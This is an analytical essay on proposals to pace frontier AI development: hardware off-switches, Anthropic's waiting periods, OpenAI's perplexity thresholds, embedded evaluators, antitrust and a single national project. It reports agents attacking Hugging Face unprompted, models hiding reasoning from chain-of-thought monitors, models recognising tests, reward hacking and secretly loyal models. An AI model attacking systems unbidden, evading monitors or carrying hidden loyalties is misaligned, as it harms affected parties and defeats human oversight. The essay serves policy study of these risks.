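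An outsider would lose some help from American developers. Partly for this reason, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably restrict its own companies' compute without losing its lead. But that conclusion is about a slowdown, and a country that paused would eventually lose any lead to a rival that kept training. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

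Eichengreen and colleagues expect repeated dealings to discourage members from cheating, because a country that gained from a breach could lose more when the agreement collapsed. This is convincing if the others can still punish the cheat afterwards, but less so if a successful breach gives one country a permanent lead, the outcome governments most fear from recursive self-improvement.

### Who gains power

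Whoever approves models would decide which AI systems the world could use. Their power would depend on the chip's design. If a model's weights were permanently built into the chip, officials would approve the model before the chips were made and could not easily withdraw it later. This would protect customers from political interference but make a dangerous flaw hard to correct once the chips were in use.

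*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more controllable design. Each chip contains many security blocks, which generate random numbers and wait for an authority to sign them with a secret key. The chip can check a signature but cannot forge one, and an old signature would almost certainly not work again. The paper's calculations assume that each block needs two signed licences a day, so the authority could stop every chip within about a day by refusing to sign. It could withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but it could also shut down a country's hospitals or businesses if they relied on AI. Requiring signatures from several governments would make abuse harder, though it might also let one government block everyone's licences.

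The companies that owned approved models would gain years of protection from newer competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulation restrained them. Critics of a slowdown made similar complaints before the plan appeared. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and prevent competition. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the same fear for smaller firms trying to catch up.

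Existing models could keep serving customers during a pause, analysts told the Los Angeles Times, so their owners might lose little revenue at first. The owners would also have a reason to race before the pause began, because any model finished and approved by the deadline could earn money for a decade. Governments could reduce these advantages by approving several models, including some that anyone may use, and by regulating prices. Companies would still compete on price, speed and the software around their models.

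Chipmakers have more to lose. On the Monday after Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, even though he had not proposed ending production of their chips. Under the plan, Nvidia's main business would have to make most of the adjustment, while firms that design chips for a single model would gain.

The governments that control the bottlenecks would gain power over countries that never signed the agreement. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan would become more important to both superpowers and more exposed to pressure from them. Because inference-only chips come from the same factories, a government could threaten to cut off ordinary AI services as well as the means to train new models. Countries with no part in the supply chain would have little protection unless the agreement guaranteed them chips.

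### Scientific preserves

Some research would still need training chips. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that countries could create "scientific preserves", international sites where researchers would use these chips for declared, transparent work. This would put a small approved project inside a system of shared limits. The sites could use chips that owners had given up, so factories would not need to make new ones at first.

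The size of a preserve would determine what it could do. Repeating Astra's run of 500,000 chip-months would take more than four years on 10,000 similar chips and about 42 years on 1,000. A small preserve could train specialised scientific models or test ways of making AI safer without passing the frontier. A preserve with 100,000 chips could repeat the run in five months, and would amount to a development monopoly, with all the difficulties of governing an international project.

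These limits would weaken as methods improved, just as a compute cap would. The host government might also seize the chips. The 1946 consultants tried to reduce a similar danger by spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, and several small preserves would likewise be safer from seizure than one large site. Publishing the preserves' results would stop any country from keeping the benefits to itself. But discoveries about efficient training would also help secret programmes, so the preserves might have to withhold some of the most useful ones.

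## Capability thresholds and waiting periods proposed by AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits for themselves and their competitors. Unlike the MIRI treaty or the hardwired pause, these limits would let developers keep their chips and go on training larger models. Anthropic mainly proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. OpenAI proposed that developers stop at agreed levels of capability until their safety methods have caught up. By early December, Anthropic was trying a short waiting period on its own, and OpenAI had not yet said where its first limit should be.

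### How the proposals developed

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

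He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments.
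3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei also favours a system of checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

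On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These arrangements might show whether a company follows its own rules, but they do not limit how capable its models may become. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company for ignoring it.

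On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman argues that people may be unable to control systems far beyond their understanding. He called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

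### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

AI companies have used their models for years to write code and make their chips calculate more efficiently. Amodei wants a rule that separates this ordinary help from full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

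People would use the waiting period to study the new model before it influenced the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could become longer over time. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

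Suppose a company builds a new frontier model every 120 days and uses each one for the research behind the next. If this research stopped during a 75-day wait, the cycle would grow to 195 days, and the company would build fewer than two models a year instead of three. In practice, its researchers could carry on with the previous model. If they worked half as fast with it, they would do 37.5 days' worth of research during the wait, and the cycle would be about 158 days.

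| Waiting period | Cycle if research stops during the wait | Cycle if research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days | 127 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 150 days |
| 75 days | 195 days | 158 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 165 days |

The wait matters more if AI speeds up research. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, so that five models took 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, the company would build all five in about 233 days without a wait. Stopping research for 75 days at the start of each cycle would raise the total to about 608 days and keep models at least 75 days apart. A 14-day wait would raise the total to only about 303 days.

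This protection is weaker if older models are good enough to do the research. In the third cycle, which needs 30 days of work with the newest model, an older model working at half speed would finish in 60 days, before a 75-day wait ended. The company would then have a successor to its newest model without having used the newest model to build it. Lawmakers who wanted to prevent this would also have to limit how soon a company could train its next model.

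Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of its Claude models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year that he hoped for in September. Häggström criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer waits unless its competitors do. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

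The rule would also need careful definitions. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable than the one before, so regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The rule would also have to cover distillation, which could transfer much of a new model's ability to a smaller one. The exemption for safety work leaves another gap, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may also make the model more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic currently decides for itself what counts as safety work.

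### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's thresholds need a way to measure how capable a model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The post, published on 22 November, also disclosed how OpenAI's models had scored since GPT-3.5.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a short text has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01. The perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2,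 for a perplexity of about 2.19.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, which is 1.15 and 0.79 for the two models above. The two middle columns of the table convert these scores, on the usual assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a score that developers agree not to go below. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw emerge as its scores fell.

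| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

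Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, while later techniques bring it out. A model's perplexity would therefore show how far its developer had advanced, whether people or AI systems had done the research. He expects AI to contribute to fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring models' reasoning. They would agree on further limits later.

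Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute as a threshold measure because it reflects better methods. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered these models.

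However, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing what dangers lay beyond it. A cautious first limit would be close to the scores developers have already reached, because nobody has studied models with higher scores.

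### Why laboratories' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, and the logarithms for its tokens add up to 900 for each model. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their models score 0.90 and 1.00. This gap of 0.10 between equally good models is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's own series has this problem, because its figures do not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits the text, after GPT-4.

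Engineers could solve this part by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Another company's model might do badly on that sample only because its developer trained it on different material. A public test would be fairer, but developers could train on the answers. An independent evaluator might test every company's models on a secret collection of varied texts. This would require each company to give the evaluator access to its unfinished models.

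Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of comparing different laboratories' scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers them not directly comparable. According to *Explained*, Pachocki also acknowledged that some text is impossible to predict perfectly, so the score has an unknown floor above zero. As models approach the floor, a small improvement in the score may go with a larger jump in intelligence, in which case equal steps between limits would allow larger and larger increases in capability.

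### What perplexity misses

After pretraining, reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This chain-of-thought reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, gives the company's pretraining scores and explains why they are a poor basis for a limit when used alone.

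Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared perplexity with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
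| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same perplexity, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose capability scores rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in perplexity. Mowshowitz likewise concludes from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress from 2023 until late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining, while pretraining has improved quickly since then.

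A limit on perplexity alone might also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's larger pretrained models recently scored lower on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. If that pattern is real, holding back pretraining could push developers towards a less safe way of gaining capability. But Kaplan warns that larger models may be better at recognising a test, which would lower their scores without making them safer.

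Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also keep embedded evaluators and a waiting period before internal use. This would be harder to evade than a single number, though companies would have to agree on how to act when the measures gave conflicting results. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies differ mainly over how much weight to give it.

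Perplexity may be more useful as a warning that monitoring is becoming less reliable. Developers often look for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can reason more internally, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought when asked. This supports OpenAI's view that the first condition for passing a limit should concern monitoring, since current methods may stop working as perplexity falls.

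### What restraint cost, and what rivals did

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. By early December, its GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, and OpenAI had already built another but not released it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half the lead. The company also held back general release of new frontier models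 until it could detect misuse more reliably.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its October filing for the share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which would have raised demand anyway. Anthropic had also built three models between August and November that it had not released. 机器之心 reports that the latest was a marked advance on Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Withholding such models protects the public from misuse, but only the waiting period limits their use in building new models.

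Meanwhile, Google continued to release models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases show that Anthropic's delay was not enough to slow the others within two months, but they do not prove that Google exploited it, because developers plan models months ahead.

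OpenAI complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is usually easier to sustain when rivals can observe it, but Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify either Anthropic's original training date or its new one.

### Who would enforce the limits

Embedded evaluators are the companies' main proposal for checking compliance. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could check when training started, whether staff had used a new model for forbidden research, and whether the developer had met the conditions for passing a threshold. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to accept them in some form.

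METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew on Anthropic's internal evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and which of its findings depended on the missing evidence.

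Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any serious limit. The best proof that a company has stayed below a threshold may be a detailed account of how it trains its models, which its competitors would want to see. A government agency could review everything and publish only whether each company has complied, but competitors would then have to trust the agency. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an agency would need rules for uncertain cases. It could require developers to wait until they had shown that they were below the limit, or let them continue until the agency had proved otherwise. The first rule would catch more breaches but cause more unnecessary delays.

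Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely would have great power over the companies it supervised. Congress could require the agency to give reasons, let companies appeal, and make long extensions expire unless renewed.

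Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He would still hold companies that comply with the federal law liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that lawsuits alone would give companies enough reason to be careful. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm, so they are a poor defence against an AI that nobody can stop.

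No American law could bind China's developers, so the third step of Amodei's plan relies on negotiation. Meanwhile, he would keep the American controls on chip exports, and he welcomed a hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September. The hotline could carry warnings about a dangerous system, but it does not limit what either country builds. Chinese officials also have reason to suspect a slowdown proposed by the country in the lead, as Soviet diplomats did in 1946, and the export controls strengthen that suspicion. Amodei expects the controls to preserve enough of an American lead for companies to take precautions. The controls might give companies months to do so, but an agreement that China helped to write would be more likely to last.

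### Laws that attach duties to thresholds

Lawmakers have already used thresholds, mostly to decide which companies get extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which brings the law closer to a limit on building AI, but crossing the threshold does not by itself stop anyone from training or selling a model.

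California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that spend billions on a model.

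These laws would be a useful starting point for the companies' proposals because they already identify developers and require them to report. The California threshold also shows the weakness of counting compute. If most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the law's duties for individual frontier models may not cover them, although Anthropic remains subject to the law as a company if it has trained a larger one. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them. Adding a capability test would help, but it would have the same measurement problems as perplexity.

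Most existing duties let a company continue its work while it complies, and it can often meet them by hiring more staff. It could not shorten a 75-day waiting period by spending more. Rules that impose a delay are therefore better suited to slowing a race than rules that only require spending, though companies have more reason to resist them.

### When an agreement to slow down becomes a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, for example by producing less or raising prices. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would have to keep using older models, which the companies could earn money from for longer. A court might see the agreement as a cartel even if it was good for safety.

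American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever their motive. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that without their ban on competitive bidding, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a small risk of defeat would be expensive for the largest AI companies.

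Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and asks governments for limited exemptions. Without an exemption, each company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. Joint safety standards are easier to defend legally than a joint decision to delay products. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but others could still sue.

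A legal waiting period would avoid most of the cartel problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of a private agreement. Passing a law takes time, however, and an antitrust exemption might let companies agree on a waiting period sooner. The risk is that companies could use safety agreements to limit competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using an agreement about pollution-control equipment to delay installing it. The companies settled without a trial. To limit this risk, an exemption for AI would need to exclude agreements on prices, customers and staff, require a government official to attend the companies' meetings, and expire after a fixed period.

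### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Le Pogam also argues that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. The concern is reasonable for audits and embedded evaluators, because much of their cost is the same for small and large developers. Some newcomers would never start if they had to build a compliance department like OpenAI's before training their first large model.

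The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for incumbents, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Leaders would have to wait while followers caught up. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and has to wait 75 days before using its new model for research. A follower without a frontier model could keep working at full speed and might close much of the gap. The rule could even discourage companies from taking the lead. That may be desirable in a race, but it would also reduce the reward for useful inventions.

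A common limit on perplexity would have a more mixed effect. The leading company would reach it first and have to stop while others caught up. Companies at the limit would then compete on reinforcement learning, products and price, where incumbents would still benefit from their customers, data and computing capacity. Companies would also disagree about where to set the limit, because each would prefer a score that its rivals were about to reach but it was not.

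Anthropic has an interest in legislation that would slow Google as much as itself, particularly while its next model is late. This does not make Amodei's argument wrong, since a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a rule that bound its rivals, because slowing down alone is expensive. Lawmakers can judge the proposals without deciding which motive is stronger. They can let independent experts set the thresholds, apply them only to models near the frontier, and give smaller developers a say before the rules take effect.

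## One national project in place of competing companies

A government could avoid the cartel problem by replacing the competing companies with a single project, since colleagues in one organisation need no antitrust exemption to agree on a pace. In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider two ways to do this, merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would create a national development monopoly, but most American plans that people compare to the Manhattan Project would do neither.

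### Contracts, shares and takeovers

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to serve it before other customers.

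The recommendation does not mention merging these companies or stopping anyone else from building AGI. Contractors would keep competing, using public money. The Commission wanted the United States to win the race, whereas people who support a monopoly for safety reasons want to end it.

The government has since used the Manhattan Project comparison for a different programme, the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. President Trump's order of November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, describes the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. Scientific American notes that the order likens the urgency of this race to the Manhattan Project but sets no defined budget. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the programme, hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tech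 Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* describes a shared platform that would include the supercomputers of the department's national laboratories, and lists six priority fields, among them biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It coordinates policy and does not build models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It may also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have told the government they will hire external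 auditors by the end of 2026 and want their independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

Trump also told *TIME* that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake, worth about $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. With a small stake, the government would not control how fast a company worked but would have a financial interest in its growth.

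Others want full public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners cannot be trusted with it. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses state control with technological independence, which private Italian or European companies could also provide.

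Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, suspects that the AI companies want nationalisation. He reasons that a company whose product could cause unlimited harm faces unlimited lawsuits, and NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* quotes him as saying such a company's only way out would be to offer the government half the business. Il Foglio points out that neither Amodei nor Altman has proposed nationalisation, so Karp is guessing at their motives. He does identify a danger for taxpayers, who would take on the liabilities along with the technology.

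Opposition comes from more than one side. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for accepting government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

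| Plan | What the government would do | Could several American companies still build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| USCC programme | Pay leading companies to build AGI | Yes |
| Genesis Mission | Provide computing and data for science | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate policy and write recommendations | Yes |
| Government stakes | Buy a minority of the shares | Yes |
| Nationalisation | Own one or more companies | Yes, unless it also merges or closes the others |
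| Single project | Merge the companies or close all but one | No |

A forced takeover would probably need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the leading AI companies would cost far more than the steel mills. A ban on large training runs with one licensed exception might be cheaper, though the excluded companies would surely sue.

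Government ownership alone does not end competition. The United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the one at Los Alamos, and the two spent decades designing rival warheads for the same government. OpenAI and Anthropic could also keep competing if they were nationalised.

### What a merger changes at home

If American AI companies really merged, they would no longer have a reason to race each other. Hadshar and Davidson accept this benefit but think it may be small, because the government could regulate competing companies instead, for example by requiring them to get approval before training a much more capable model. A merger would also end some benefits of competition. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products when customers can tell the difference.

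The benefit of a merger therefore depends on how good regulation would be without one. The two authors wrote in 2024 that regulating the race between Western companies seemed quite feasible, though they admitted that it is hard to regulate such a new field well. By early December 2026 the federal government had obtained a voluntary accord on audits, but no federal law limited the pace of development. This lack of regulation strengthens the case for a merger somewhat, but a Congress that cannot agree on a waiting period is unlikely to agree on merging some of the most valuable companies in the country.

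### The race with China

A government can merge or close companies only where its law applies. China's developers would keep building AI, and an American monopoly would have no more authority over them than American companies have now. The number of competitors would fall from several to two, and each might be closer to its government than before.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that having fewer competitors reduces the risk of disaster, but that greater hostility between them can remove much of the benefit. Suppose two national projects that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (enmity 1) replace five teams that would moderately dislike losing to each other (enmity 0.5). With μ = 2, the model's risk of disaster falls only from 45% to 42% if every team knows everyone's capability, and from 44% to 33% if each team knows only its own.

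A merger might also increase the American lead by pooling chips, which would allow more caution later. ChinaTalk's figures equate sixteen times as much compute with a lead of about 13 months, or about 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, five companies with equal amounts of compute would gain about 7.5 months by pooling it. If one company already had half the total, pooling would double its compute and add only about three months.

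The gain from merging would happen once, and China could make the same move. If China also merged five equal companies, each side would have five times as much compute per project and the ratio would still be sixteen. Forethought adds that China might merge faster and more efficiently, which would shrink the American lead. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, and a single organisation would probably try fewer ideas. China could respond by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the project's chips come from.

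A national project could also gain several months on Chinese developers, without any extra chips, by selling no public access to its models. This assumes that Chinese developers offset around half of the American compute advantage by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). But withholding the models would also deny them to everyone else, including American businesses and researchers.

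Even a larger lead would help only if the government used it to slow down. A government that had taken over the industry to beat China would find it awkward to pause partway through. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect on the race with China is unclear, but their best guess is that China would speed up and the race would intensify. Their view could change if China turned out to have too little compute to respond.

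### Stolen weights

Even if one project has a monopoly on training, anyone who steals a trained model's weights can run it. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief avoids the cost of the original training run and can train the model further for new purposes. A single theft could therefore undo a monopoly that had taken years to build.

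Fewer projects should mean fewer places to steal model weights from. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer than the five companies together, and it would probably be better protected, since it could draw on government security and a larger budget.

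But thieves would try harder to steal from a single project, because it would hold the most valuable file in the country. Foreign intelligence agencies would concentrate on it, possibly before its defences were ready. In the example, the project would be the worse choice only if this extra effort raised its risk of theft above 41%. That seems a high threshold, but the comparison makes the single project look better than it should, because a theft from the weakest of five companies would matter less than a theft from the leader. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined.

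The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard at their own expense. Hadshar and Davidson think this would work well enough, but say they are not security experts. They suspect that centralising would do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would want this one most.

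The risk of theft also reduces the value of a lead. If the United States were 12 months ahead and there was a 50% chance that China would steal the weights and catch up at once, the expected lead would be only six months. Better security would therefore increase the expected lead, much as faster research would, and give the United States less reason to race. Extremely poor security might also discourage racing, because a rival would immediately copy whatever was built, but it would put dangerous models within reach of many more people.

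### Power inside one project

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because of the power it would hold. It would control more chips, staff and money than any company does now. Competing companies release their best models partly because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A single project would not face that pressure, so it could keep its best models for itself and the government. Other people would then have weaker tools for earning a living, checking official claims or organising opposition.

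The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies, because a president has limited time and can follow one project much more closely than five. This closeness would make the project easier to supervise, but it would remove a possible check on the president.

The worst case is a coup. A small group inside the project might train its models to have secret loyalties, a hidden tendency to favour that group's interests. Engineers at a rival company might notice this and would gain by exposing it, but in a monopoly most of the people able to notice would work for the project. Competition is still only a partial protection, because companies in a fierce race might skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

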